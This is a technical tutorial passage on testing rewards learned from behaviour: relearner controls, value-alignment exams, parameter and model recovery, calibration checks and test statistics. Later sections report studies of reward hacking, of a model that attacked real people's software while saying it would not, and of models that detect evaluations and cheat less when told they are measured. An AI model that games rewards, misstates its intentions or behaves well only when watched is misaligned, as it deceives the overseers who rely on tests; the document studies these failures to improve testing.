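In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with a 7-billion-parameter model and five known reward models. For each prompt, their method takes one answer from the trained model and four from the base model, and learns a reward that picks out the trained model's answer. They then trained the base model on this reconstructed reward, using the same algorithm and settings that had produced the trained model.

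In the next table, the reward gap is how much more ground-truth reward the original trained model earned than the relearner. The win rate is how often the GPT-4 judge preferred the relearner's answer, so 50% means no overall preference.

| Known reward model | Rank correlation with the reconstruction | Reward gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 0.06 | 49.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 48.9% |
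| RM-HH | 0.87 | 0.13 | 48.5% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 0.16 | 47.8% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 0.26 | 45.8% |

The relearners came closer to the original models when the reconstructed reward correlated better with the known one. In a comparison of methods, the base model earned 2.15, the original trained model 4.55 and the relearner 4.41. The relearner therefore achieved about 94% of the original trained model's gain over the base model.

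This doesn't show that the two rewards match. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without building a separate reward model, did slightly better, earning 4.52 with a win rate of 49.6%. A new model can therefore reproduce the trained model's behaviour without recovering an explicit reward. The relearner's low KL divergence from the original trained model, 0.024, is also less impressive given that the base model's was already only 0.046.

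Beigi and colleagues proved that, under their model of how training changes answers, their comparisons determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to one prompt, for example, doesn't change which answer is best. A tester should therefore calculate correlations separately for each prompt, so that these constants don't affect the result. But the proof assumes that the learner can compare all possible answers. In practice, it has only a limited sample and may learn nothing about answers that both models rarely give.

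The relearner's training included a penalty for moving away from the base model. Harmful answers that the reconstructed reward overrates stay rare only while this penalty is strong. Suppose the base model gives a harmful answer once in a million times, and the reconstructed reward wrongly scores it 5 higher than all other answers. Ideal training would raise its share of answers to about 0.015% with a penalty strength of 1, but to 99.8% with a strength of 0.25. To look for errors like this, a tester can weaken the penalty, start from a different base model and use new kinds of prompts, training a control on the known reward each time.

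In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on learned rewards with a control trained on the true reward, a toxicity classifier. Their method keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and narrows it over five rounds of data. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the distribution's average reward after the first round, its answers became repetitive, drifted off topic and broke off abruptly. Training on rewards from the later rounds produced fluent answers and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did. Because a toxicity classifier doesn't measure whether an answer makes sense, testers should also read some of the outputs.

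### Separate a bad reward from a failed optimiser

A relearner can do badly because the learned reward is wrong or because the training algorithm failed to find a good policy. Scoring the relearner and the control under both rewards helps tell these causes apart. The table shows three possible results for the garden. In the first, the learned reward contains the false reward behind the shed. In the other two, the learned reward is correct, but the tester doesn't know that yet.

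| Relearner: true return | Relearner: learned return | Control: true return | Control: learned return | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 15 | 6 | 6 | The reward is wrong |
| −3 | −3 | 6 | 6 | The relearner's training failed |
| −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | Training failed on both rewards |

In the first row, the learned reward ranks the two agents in the wrong order, which is an error in the reward regardless of how well the algorithm worked. In the second row, the control's policy earns more learned reward than the relearner's, so training failed to find a better policy. The learned reward might still contain errors, but the tester can't detect them from this run and should train for longer and with more seeds. In the third row, the algorithm can't solve the task even with the true reward, so the tester needs a better algorithm or an easier environment.

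Even if the control succeeds, the algorithm may still fail to optimise the learned reward. Two rewards with the same best policy can differ in how hard they are to optimise, for instance if one gives feedback at every step and the other only at the end. In a small gridworld, the tester can avoid this problem by calculating the best policy exactly. On the 6-step map, the best policy under a learned penalty of 3 crosses the bed and has a regret of 1. If a relearner takes three extra steps before crossing, its regret is 4, with 1 from the wrong reward and 3 from poor training.

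*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a ground-truth control to test learned rewards that score videos of robots. These rewards didn't come from IRL, but the method applies equally well to rewards that do. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before this training, it succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. Training on a learned reward called Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points but raised wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the ground truth, the simulator's record of whether the robot had completed the task, raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. The starting policy, algorithm and amount of training were the same, so the researchers could attribute the extra wrong-drawer failures to the learned reward.

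The success rate alone would have suggested that Robometer worked. Wrong-drawer failures increased because opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored well above most of the robot's other failures, which made little progress. Training replaced some of the low-scoring failures with successes and others with wrong-drawer failures. The same thing happened on a physical robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the true reward. A tester should therefore count each kind of serious error separately as well as calculating the average return.

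An implausibly high learned return can also be a sign of a bad reward. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a run in which an agent trained on a frozen reward model exploited the model's errors. The predicted return rose far above anything the agent could have earned, while its true performance collapsed. Only one random seed was affected this badly, and the average over seeds barely changed, so the tester should look at every run.

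Poor training can hide a bad reward as well as make a good one look bad. In the garden, a relearner that stops exploring before it finds the corner behind the shed will take the detour and score a perfect 6. In a more realistic example, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used feedback to correct flawed rewards, then trained new agents on the results. The agents did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But the glucose agent got worse when the researchers trained it for much longer than they had during the repair. They suggest giving new agents the same amount of training as was used in the repair. That is sensible for someone using the reward, but a tester should also train some relearners for much longer, because later users may have a stronger algorithm or more computing power.

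## Write a short exam for an agent's values

Training new agents takes a lot of computing, and the tester has to repeat it for every learned reward. The tester could use less computing by writing a few questions once and putting them to any robot, like a driving test. Brown and colleagues call this problem value alignment verification. It is easier than IRL because the tester only needs to find out whether the robot would behave well enough under the person's reward, not what the robot's own reward is.

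They define "well enough" with a tolerance, ε (epsilon). A robot's policy π′ is ε-aligned with a person whose reward is R if, in every state s,

V\*(s) − V^π′(s) ≤ ε

Here V\*(s) is the highest true reward any policy could expect from s onwards, and V^π′(s) is what the robot's policy would expect to earn. The tolerance ε is the largest regret the tester will accept, and ε = 0 means exact alignment. The condition covers every state, so a robot fails if it does well from the usual starting point but badly from another.

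A false pass occurs when a misaligned robot passes the exam, and a false failure occurs when an aligned robot fails it. Suppose the tester accepts a regret of 1 on the flowerbed maps. A robot with a learned penalty of 3 loses exactly 1 on the 6-step map, so failing it for that would be a false failure. A robot with no penalty loses 3 on the original map, but it would pass an exam that used only the 8-step map, because crossing is the right choice there.

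The tester looks for the shortest exam that keeps both error rates below chosen limits. Those limits should depend on how many robots are likely to be misaligned. If both error rates are 5% and 900 of 1,000 candidate robots are misaligned, 45 misaligned robots and 95 aligned ones will pass, so about a third of the robots that pass will be misaligned.

### Turn the person's best choices into questions

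The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the person and the robot share. For the flowerbed, the features are goals reached, steps taken and beds crossed, with true weights of 10, −1 and −5. Let Φ(s, a) be the total of each feature, discounted if necessary, that the person can expect after taking action a in state s and then following their best policy. The value of the action is the weights w multiplied by these totals. If a is a best action and b is not, then

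w · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

On the original map, the detour has features (1, 4, 0) and the short path has (1, 2, 1), so the difference is (0, 2, −1). The true weights give 2 × (−1) + 5 = 3, which is positive, as it should be. For a robot that subtracts d for each step and f for the flowers, the detour scores higher exactly when f > 2d.

For each state, the tester writes one inequality for every pair of a best action and an inferior one. The weights that satisfy all of these inequalities form a region with flat sides, called the aligned reward polytope. It resembles the consistent reward set but leaves out the boundaries, where best and inferior actions tie.

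Brown and colleagues proved that a robot whose weights lie inside this region is exactly aligned, provided it always maximises its own reward. Because the inequalities are strict, every action that the person's best policy avoids is worse under these weights than the action the policy takes, with no ties. No single change can improve that policy, so it is optimal for the robot too.

The proof has a gap when several actions tie for best under the person's reward. Suppose a walker can go to a shop worth 6 to the person, or to a fork that leads to a café or a library, each worth 5. A robot values the shop at 6, the café at 0 and the library at 8. If the tester assumes an even split at the fork, the fork is worth 4 to the robot, so the robot appears to prefer the shop. It would actually go to the library, which is worth 1 less to the person than the shop. The guarantee holds if tied actions have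 the same expected features. Otherwise the tester should compare the shop with the café and the library separately.

Many of the inequalities are redundant. On a map with a detour of n steps, the person prefers the detour when f > (n − 2)d. With the true weights, maps with detours of 3 to 10 steps give these conditions:

| Detour | The robot must satisfy |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | f > d |
| 4 steps | f > 2d |
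| 5 steps | f > 3d |
| 6 steps | f > 4d |
| 7 steps | Nothing, because the paths tie |
| 8 steps | f < 6d |
| 9 steps | f < 7d |
| 10 steps | f < 8d |

To check whether a question is redundant, the tester searches for weights that satisfy all the other questions but fail this one. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear inequalities, does this search quickly. If no such weights exist, the question is redundant and can be removed. Here, only the 6-step and 8-step maps remain. Together they imply that d is positive, and the other five conditions follow.

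The reward for the goal is not in the table because both paths reach the goal. A robot that gave the goal a negative reward would therefore pass this exam. If the robot could also stay at home for a return of 0, the tester would need a third question about whether crossing the bed to reach the goal is better than staying at home.

### Two comparisons for an island

Brown and colleagues tried the method on an island map adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The person's reward is 50 for the goal, −1 for each ordinary cell and −50 for each cell of water. After they removed the redundant questions, two comparisons between trajectories were enough to verify any rational robot. The robot has to prefer moving to the goal over visiting more ordinary cells in the first comparison, and ordinary cells over water in the second.

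A simplified version with no discounting shows what such questions rule out. Suppose the first question compares stepping onto the goal with stepping onto two more ordinary cells, and the second compares a route over three ordinary cells with a route over one ordinary cell and one water cell.

| Robot's weights (goal, ordinary, water) | First comparison | Second comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
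| 50, −1, −50 | 50 against −2 | −3 against −51 | Pass |
| 5, −1, −3 | 5 against −2 | −3 against −4 | Pass |
| 50, −1, 0 | 50 against −2 | −3 against −1 | Fail |
| 1, 1, −50 | 1 against 2 | 3 against −49 | Fail |

The third robot is indifferent to water, and the fourth prefers wandering to finishing. The second passes even though its numbers are far from the person's. That is acceptable if it takes the same routes, but it might take a different one on an island where the dry route was much longer.

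The trajectories in a question need not be sensible. On a similar map with lava, the preferred trajectory in one question starts in the lava and bumps into a wall before leaving. No good robot would do this, but comparing it with a worse trajectory still shows how the robot weighs lava against ordinary cells.

### Choose what to ask about

The number of questions the tester needs depends on what the robot can report. In the table, k is the number of features and m is the largest number of states that one action can lead to.

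| What the tester asks for | Questions needed | What a pass proves about a rational robot |
|---|---|---|
| Its reward weights | 1 | Exact alignment |
| Its rewards in particular states | At most k | Exact alignment |
| Its values for states and actions | At most k(m + 1) | Exact alignment |
| Its preferences between trajectories | Few, as each random comparison tends to rule out a share of the remaining weights | Exact alignment, if only aligned weights remain |
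| Its actions | Varies | Nothing certain |

Rewards in k well-chosen states are enough to find the weights because each gives a linear equation in them. Values take more questions because the tester has to work out each reward by subtracting the discounted value of what comes next from the state's value. For the flowerbed, with three features and no slipping, the first three rows take one, three and at most six questions.

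Action questions treat the robot as a black box. The tester puts it in a state and watches what it does. Suppose a robot tramples the flowers on one walk in 100. It will answer 100 questions in a row correctly about 37% of the time, and the tester would need about 300 questions for a 95% chance of catching it. Catching a robot that trampled them less often would take more questions. Brown and colleagues used this kind of case to prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment. A tester could establish it in a small environment by reading the probability of every action in every state, but a sample of actions doesn't provide those probabilities.

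They therefore tested three rules of thumb for choosing which states to watch the robot in. The first selects critical states, where the best action is much better than the average one. The second takes demonstrations that would teach the person's reward to an IRL learner, hides the actions and has the robot fill them in. The third uses only the states that produce the non-redundant inequalities. All three are designed never to fail an exactly aligned robot, so their errors are false passes.

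On random grids, exams about reward weights or preferences made no mistakes, as the theory predicts. Among the action exams, the teaching method was the most accurate. The inequality method needed fewer questions but passed more misaligned robots. The critical-state exam grew with the size of the grid even when the reward was no more complicated, because it repeated questions about the same danger in different places. These results favour preference questions for a robot that can answer them, and the teaching method for one that can only act.

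### When nobody can write the reward down

Most people can't state their reward as weights, but they can compare examples, and each comparison gives an inequality of the same kind. The exam then consists of questions the person has already answered, and the robot passes if it gives the same answers.

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) suggests asking the person questions whose answers would change how the learned reward ranks behaviour, instead of trying to find the reward's exact weights. Once all the remaining candidate rewards rank behaviour the same way, more questions won't change the ranking.

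Some of the questions the person answered are poor exam questions. If two trajectories are almost equally good, a robot within the tolerance could reasonably choose either. Brown and colleagues therefore estimated the person's reward from all the answers and kept only questions where the estimated difference in reward between the two trajectories was at least ε. They also removed duplicate and redundant questions. Comparisons between two bad trajectories can make an exam too strict, since a robot that would never choose either one can still fail for ranking them wrongly. When the researchers generated extra questions at random, almost no robot passed.

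The main experiment used a driving simulator in which each question compares two paths for a car near another vehicle. A simulated person with a known reward answered 10, 25, 50 or 100 questions. The best exams classified 100% of the candidate rewards correctly, and one of these used only six of its 100 original questions. Collecting more than 50 answers improved accuracy very little.

For the 100% figure, the researchers counted a candidate as aligned if it agreed with the true reward on every sufficiently clear-cut question in a pool of more than 1,000. The six questions therefore predicted the answers to the rest of the pool, but nobody measured how much true reward the resulting drivers would lose. These exams were also the best of those generated using ten synthetic people, four different numbers of answers and 51 values of ε.

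In a pilot with real preferences, accuracy peaked at 72%. The candidate rewards were chosen so that roughly half would count as aligned, and guessing would therefore score about 50%. The preferences came from the researchers themselves, who labelled a reward as aligned if one trajectory it produced looked reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified", because a reward can produce a good trajectory and still be wrong in places the car rarely reaches. If the exam caught such an error, the scoring would mark the exam wrong. The result is too uncertain to show how well the method works with real people, and the ways they differ from synthetic ones need a separate test.

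### Two environments for every possible map

All the exams so far cover a particular environment or a known set of them. Brown and colleagues also proved that two specially built environments are enough to verify ε-alignment in every environment that has the same states and the same reward for each state, even if the actions and transitions differ.

The proof adapts the gambles that Amin and Singh used to find an unknown reward, and again rescales rewards to run from 0 to 1. The robot can stay where it is or take a gamble that leads to either the person's best state or their worst, and α is now the probability of reaching the best.

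Suppose the path has a rescaled reward of 0.6, the discount factor is 0.9 and ε is 1. In the first environment, α is 0.55 and the robot should stay on the path. In the second, α is 0.65 and it should gamble. If it does both, its own rescaled reward for the path lies between 0.55 and 0.65. The tester sets different odds for each state, so two complete policies are enough to check every state. Amin and Singh's method needed 19 environments for 64 states because it had to search for each reward, whereas the tester already knows what each reward should be.

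The margin of 0.05 comes from the formula ε(1 − γ)/2. An error of 0.05 at every step adds up to 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5 over an endless episode. In the worst case the robot undervalues the best policy by 0.5 and overvalues its own by 0.5, for a total regret of 1. If the environments have different discount factors, the tester has to use the highest. At 0.99, the margin shrinks to 0.005.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. As in Amin and Singh's proof, the tester must control every transition and see the robot's complete policy. The robot must understand these unfamiliar environments and plan perfectly in them, so the theorem doesn't cover a policy that has only learned habits from one map. Its reward also can't be the same everywhere. A robot with an all-zero reward is indifferent to every gamble, so it could give all the right answers by chance and then do anything.

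*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) drops the assumption of a single true reward and examines whether a system that meets a sample of requirements will also meet unseen ones drawn from the same distribution. This approach suits people who can't agree on a reward, but a guarantee that the system will meet unseen requirements doesn't show that the requirements reflect what those people want.

### Features the tester left out

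The robot behind the garden shed shows what happens when the tester and the robot don't share features. Suppose its weights for the goal, steps and flowers are correct, and its only error is the false reward for standing in that corner. It will answer every question about those three features correctly, and the exam has no question about the corner because the tester didn't know it mattered to the robot.

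Brown and colleagues reply that robots can sometimes detect when their features don't explain a person's choices and ask for new ones. They add that an exam may still be useful if the shared features only approximately describe the person's reward. Both points are reasonable, but neither restores the proof. The first also addresses only features the robot lacks, not extra ones it has.

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Verification and Learning Using Explanations*, propose an exam in which the agent explains its reward. In their example, a self-driving car learns from recordings of a driver who always stops for people walking dogs. The recordings contain no dogs on their own, so the car might have learned to stop for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for anything on the road, including leaves. A person asks the car to explain its reward in a chosen situation, and the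 car reports how much each feature contributed. A low weight on dogs shows that the car may not stop for a dog on its own.

When an explanation fails, the car offers explanations from other rewards that fit the recordings, and the person picks the better one. This both finds the fault and repairs the reward. Mahmud and colleagues point out that the earlier exam can't make that repair. However, each explanation covers only one situation, so somebody still has to think of asking about dogs.

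### Agents that make mistakes

A robot can have the right reward and still choose badly. A Boltzmann-rational robot with the correct penalty and β = 1 picks the better path 73% of the time on each of the 6-step and 8-step maps, so it passes the exam by getting both questions right only 53% of the time. A robot with an incorrect penalty of 3 and the same β passes by luck 26% of the time.

Asking each question 25 times and taking the majority answer cuts false failures from 47% to 1.3% and false passes from 26% to 0.7%. The majority answer shows what the robot's reward favours, but it doesn't show how the robot will behave on a single walk. If the robot makes as many mistakes in the garden as in the exam, the tester should count the regret those mistakes cause.

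An agent's answers may also fail to match its actions. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an AI model that had tried to attack real people's software during a security test. In simulated repeats, it often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A tester who asked only preference questions would have missed this, so testers should also watch what the agent does.

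### Agents that recognise the exam

An agent that can tell an exam from ordinary use in effect has an extra feature that the tester left out. It could avoid the flowers during tests and trample them at other times. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proved that when behaviour can depend on signs of a test, a finite set of behavioural tests can't determine what the agent will do elsewhere. To show that such an agent can exist, he trained a small language model that complied fully when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation but less reliably when the same intent was only implied.

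Recent models often reason about whether they are being tested. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Suspecting a test doesn't always change behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling AI agents they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation measured raised or lowered their scores, depending on whether the description was correct. All six models they studied also did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use, so a mistaken guess about an exam's purpose can cause false failures.

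A newer model did respond to a general hint. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% with one added line stating that the environment measured agent behaviour. The same line lowered its predecessor's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's could turn a failed exam into a pass.

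Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour in an exam as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated, partly because the model they studied gave invalid reasons for thinking so. A pass is weaker evidence, but the tester can strengthen it by setting the same choice twice, once as an obvious exam question and once in the middle of ordinary work, and comparing the results.

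In a small simulation, a simpler solution is for the tester to freeze the learned reward, read its numbers directly and calculate the best policy, so that no agent has a chance to recognise the test.

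## Check the inference code and the statistics

A learned reward may fail a test because of a bug or too little recorded behaviour, and it may pass by luck. The tester should rule out these explanations before drawing conclusions about values.

### Recover rewards that are already known

Cognitive scientists face a similar problem when they fit models of choice to people's behaviour, and they start with a check called parameter recovery. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) recommends simulating data with known parameters, fitting the model to those data, and comparing the fitted parameters with the true ones. If the two correlate only weakly, or the fitted values are consistently too high or too low, either the code has a bug or the experiment collects too little data. In Wilson and Collins's experience, a bug is fairly likely.

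For the flowerbed, the tester would simulate walkers with many different penalties, give the learner 100 walks from each, and plot the learned penalties against the true ones. The plot is needed because a correlation can be high even when the errors are large. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* gives the customary labels of "good" for a correlation above 0.75 and "excellent" for one above 0.90. But a learner with β set to 0.5 when the true value is 1 turns every penalty f into 2f − 2, apart from random error. It learns penalties of 3, 5 and 7 as 4, 8 and 12. With enough walks, the correlation is almost 1, although most of the answers are badly wrong.

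Running the check with far more data than a real experiment would collect helps to separate bugs from errors caused by too little data. *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* first used 25,000 trials per simulated participant, and the correlation between true and recovered values was above 0.97 for all six parameters. With a realistic 200 trials, the correlation for one parameter fell to 0.85, so its errors came mainly from having too little data. On the original flowerbed map, the standard error for a penalty of 5 is 0.47 with 100 walks and 0.047 with 10,000. If the learner's estimate is still wrong by 1 after 10,000 walks, the tester should look for a bug or a wrong assumption.

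Repeating the experiment with the same simulated person also helps. In *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*, each simulated person completed the same experiment 100 times. The spread of the 100 estimates shows how much they vary by chance, and the difference between their average and the true value shows the bias.

Recovery can work for some parameter values and fail for others. With a penalty of 8, a walker with β = 1 crosses the bed on only 0.25% of walks on the original map. About 78% of 100-walk records would contain no crossings, which would make the best-fitting penalty infinite. Ofir and Landau (2025), in *A drift-diffusion model of temporal generalization outperforms existing models*, found a similar limit when they modelled how people judge whether two durations are equal. Their fits tended to overestimate the longest duration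 a person would accept as equal when its true value was above 0.8 seconds, because the longest duration in the task was 0.7 seconds. Wilson and Collins advise testing the range of values that real data produce, so poor recovery at 8 may not matter if nobody's penalty is above 6.

Wilson and Collins also recommend checking whether the fitted parameters trade off against each other, as β and the penalty do on the original flowerbed map. Adding a parameter can help recover the others, even if it is of no interest itself. When they simulated players who favoured the left-hand of two slot machines, they recovered the players' learning rates much better by including that bias in the model. If a walker prefers turning left, the model may need to include that bias too.

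The search for the best-fitting reward can stop at a local optimum, a reward that fits better than similar rewards but worse than one further away. Wilson and Collins suggest starting the search from many points and keeping the best result. In a simulation, the tester can also calculate how probable the recorded behaviour is under the true reward. If it is less probable under the fitted reward than under the true one, the search has failed.

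Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026) used these checks in *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, a study of people choosing between coloured options on a screen. Only the colour affected the chance of a reward, but people also learned to favour screen positions where they had recently been rewarded. A parameter λ (lambda) measured how far they relied on colour, and a value of 1 meant that they ignored position. Before fitting the model to people, the researchers simulated 200 agents with widely varying parameters, each making 200 choices. When they fitted the model to the simulated choices, the estimates of all seven parameters correlated highly with the true values.

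They then simulated another 200 agents who ignored position but chose at random on a third of trials, as if their attention had lapsed. The fitted λ was still 1, so the lapses did not show up as a preference. IRL testers could run the same check with a walker that sometimes moves at random. Even so, Wilson and Collins describe successful recovery as a best case, because the same model usually generates and fits the data, which is the inverse crime again.

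### Find out whether fitting picks the right planner

Parameter recovery starts from a planner the tester has already chosen. Model recovery tests whether fitting could have identified that planner. The tester generates records of behaviour from every candidate planner, fits every candidate to each record, and counts how often the best-fitting planner is the one that generated the record.

A planner with more adjustable parameters usually fits better even when it is wrong, so the comparison needs either held-out behaviour or a penalty for complexity. Wilson and Collins use the Bayesian information criterion:

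BIC = k ln(T) − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of parameters, T is the number of choices, and L is the probability of the record under the best-fitting parameters. We select the planner with the lowest BIC. With 100 walks, an extra parameter has to raise ln(L) by more than 2.3 to lower the BIC.

Model recovery often needs more data than testers expect. Ofir and Landau compared four models, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. With 225 trials per simulated participant, they identified the correct model in 39% to 64% of cases, depending on which model it was. Tripling the number of trials raised this to between 52% and 80%. More data of the same kind doesn't always help. If a Boltzmann-rational walker and one who sometimes overlooks the detour take it equally often, testers can't distinguish them by recording more walks on the original flowerbed map.

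A high recovery rate also doesn't mean that the best-fitting planner is probably the true one. Wilson and Collins simulated five kinds of slot-machine player. Fitting always identified the random players, but identified the most complex kind only 30% of the time. Yet when the random model fitted best, there was only a 54% chance that it had generated the data, because noisy players of other kinds also looked random. When the most complex model fitted best, the chance was 97%. Both probabilities assume that the five kinds are equally common. A tester who wants to know whether someone who seems short-sighted really is needs the probability that the best-fitting model generated the data.

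One planner can also be a special case of another. Ben-Artzi and colleagues compared their full model with a reduced one that fixed λ at 1. The full model predicted choices much better when it had generated the data, but the two predicted equally well when the reduced model had, because the full model is identical to the reduced one when λ is 1. On those data the fitted λ was about 1, which showed that the extra parameter was unnecessary.

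### Check the learner's uncertainty

A Bayesian learner outputs a posterior, its probability distribution over rewards after seeing the behaviour. Testing the learner on one known reward isn't enough to check the posterior, because a correct learner's 90% interval will miss the true reward in about one test in ten, while a faulty learner's intervals may be so wide that they include it every time.

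Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, test the posterior over many true values instead. For the flowerbed, simulation-based calibration (SBC) works as follows:

1. Draw a true penalty at random from the learner's prior, for example anywhere from 0 to 10 with equal probability.
2. Simulate 20 walks by a walker with that penalty, using the learner's own demonstrator model.
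3. Give the learner the walks and take 99 independent draws from its posterior.
4. Count how many of the 99 draws are below the true penalty. This rank is between 0 and 99.
5. Repeat the first four steps 1,000 times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the inference is correct, the true penalty and the 99 draws all come from the same distribution given the walks, so the true penalty is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks.

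Suppose the tester groups the ranks into ten bars, from 0–9 to 90–99. Each bar should contain about 100 of the 1,000 runs, though the count will usually vary by chance between about 76 and 125. The next table gives the expected counts for some faulty learners, assuming bell-shaped posteriors.

| Learner's posterior | Lowest bar | Each middle bar | Highest bar | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 100 | 100 | Flat |
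| Half the correct width | 260 | 50 | 260 | U |
| Twice the correct width | 7 | 190 | 7 | Hump |
| Too high by half a standard deviation | 215 | 90 | 40 | Slanted |

An overconfident learner produces the U shape because the truth often lies outside its narrow range of draws. A learner that overestimates penalties produces a histogram that slopes down to the right, because most of its draws are above the truth. If it underestimates them, the histogram slopes up.

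A U shape can also appear because many programs produce each posterior draw by slightly changing the previous one, which makes the draws cluster together. Talts and colleagues recommend keeping only draws that are far enough apart in the sequence to be nearly independent. They also suggest about 20 runs per bar, so 200 runs would be enough for a first look at ten bars.

When a reward has many weights, the tester makes a histogram for each. With 20 weights and ten bars per histogram, about two of the 200 bars will fall outside the 99% range even if the learner is correct. The tester can also rank other quantities, such as the return of a particular policy, which may matter more than any single weight.

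If the learner is limited to a few possible rewards, such as penalties of 0, 2 and 5, many draws will equal the true value, which leaves its rank among them unclear. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) solve this by choosing the true value's rank at random among the ties. They also point out that a failed check doesn't show whether the simulator, the learner's model or the inference algorithm is at fault. A pass means the three agree with each other, but it doesn't show that real people behave like the model.

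### A learner that ignores the behaviour can pass

Suppose a bug stops the learner from reading the walks, so it always returns its prior. The true penalty and all 99 draws then come from the same prior, so every rank is equally likely and the histogram is flat, even though the learner has learned nothing from the walks.

Log loss detects this failure. With penalties of 0, 2 and 5 equally likely and β = 1, a correct learner's log loss averages about 0.19 after ten walks on the original map. The learner that returns its prior stays at 1.10 however many walks it sees. Besides calibration, *From Mice to Trains* (2026) checks how much the data narrow the posterior and how closely the estimates match the true values.

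Something similar may have happened in a test of methods for estimating physical quantities. In *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification*, Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues (2026) found that one competing method had flatter histograms than the others when data were scarce, but didn't improve much with more data. They think the method was pulling its answers towards the prior.

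Modrák and colleagues found a way to detect the problem within SBC. The tester calculates how probable the walks are under the true penalty and under each of the 99 draws, then ranks those probabilities. If a penalty of 5 produced 19 detours in 20 walks, that record is more probable under a penalty of 5 than under most randomly chosen penalties. If the learner has ignored the walks, the true penalty will rank high too often and the histogram will slope upwards.

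*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of measure for 100 random gridworlds. It compares its method, QVIRL, with AVRIL, an older fast method, and ValueWalk, a slow method that samples from the true posterior. Log density is the equivalent of log loss for continuous rewards, with the sign reversed, so higher is better.

| Method | Log density of the true reward | True rewards inside 90% intervals |
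|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | −2.43 | 88.8% |
| QVIRL | −2.44 | 90.1% |
| AVRIL | −7.57 | 52.1% |

AVRIL was far too confident. The researchers also found that setting one of its parameters too low made it return the prior. Its intervals would then have contained about 90% of the true rewards, and only the log density would have revealed the problem.

### Seeds, intervals and worst cases

A random seed is a number that determines a program's random choices. The tester should vary the seeds for the environments, the demonstrations and the training, because each can change the result. The code can also change the result. In DERAIL, different implementations of the same algorithm got very different scores.

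Runs that share a learned reward are not independent tests of the learner. McKinney and colleagues trained five relearners on each of ten rewards. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1 between rewards and also 1 between relearners trained on the same reward. Treating the 50 scores as independent gives a standard error of 0.20, but the correct figure is 0.35. Even with unlimited relearners, it would stay above 0.31, so the tester should learn more rewards rather than train more relearners.

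Proportions need confidence intervals too. *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer* reports that model recovery succeeded in 104 of 120 simulated datasets for one model and 101 of 120 for another. The 95% intervals are about 79% to 92% and 77% to 90%, so the results are not good evidence that one model is easier to recover than the other.

Individual results can vary widely even when the standard error is small. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one 100, QVIRL's average policy score was 70.8, with a standard error of 2.1 over 100 gridworlds. That implies a standard deviation of about 21, so the score must have been far below average in some gridworlds.

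Bajgar and colleagues also measured how each policy would do under the 10% of plausible rewards that suited it worst. QVIRL averaged 49.0 and ValueWalk 59.9, a gap of about 11 points, although their average scores under the true reward differed by less than 5. This test measures risk from uncertainty about one person's reward, so the tester still needs the worst scores across environments and simulated people.

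### How many tests without a failure are enough?

The tester must define failure, for example as regret above 0.5, before estimating how often a learner fails. If the learner fails in 1% of environments, the probability that it passes n independent tests in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which is 5.004% for 298 tests and 4.95% for 299. After 299 tests without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, because a learner with a failure rate of 1% or higher would pass all 299 less than 5% of the time.

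The general formula, rounded up to a whole number, is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

where p is the failure rate to rule out. Ruling out 10% takes 29 tests and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. Twenty clean tests show only that the rate is below about 14%. The tester has to fix the number in advance and count every test. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 tests to support the 1% claim.

For the claim to be about a learner, each test needs a new simulated person, a new record of behaviour and a new environment. If the learner produces 30 rewards and the tester tries each on ten maps, the 300 results may amount to far fewer independent tests. In the extreme case, each reward either passes on every map or fails on every map, so there are only 30 independent tests. If all 30 pass, the result shows that the failure rate is below about 10%.

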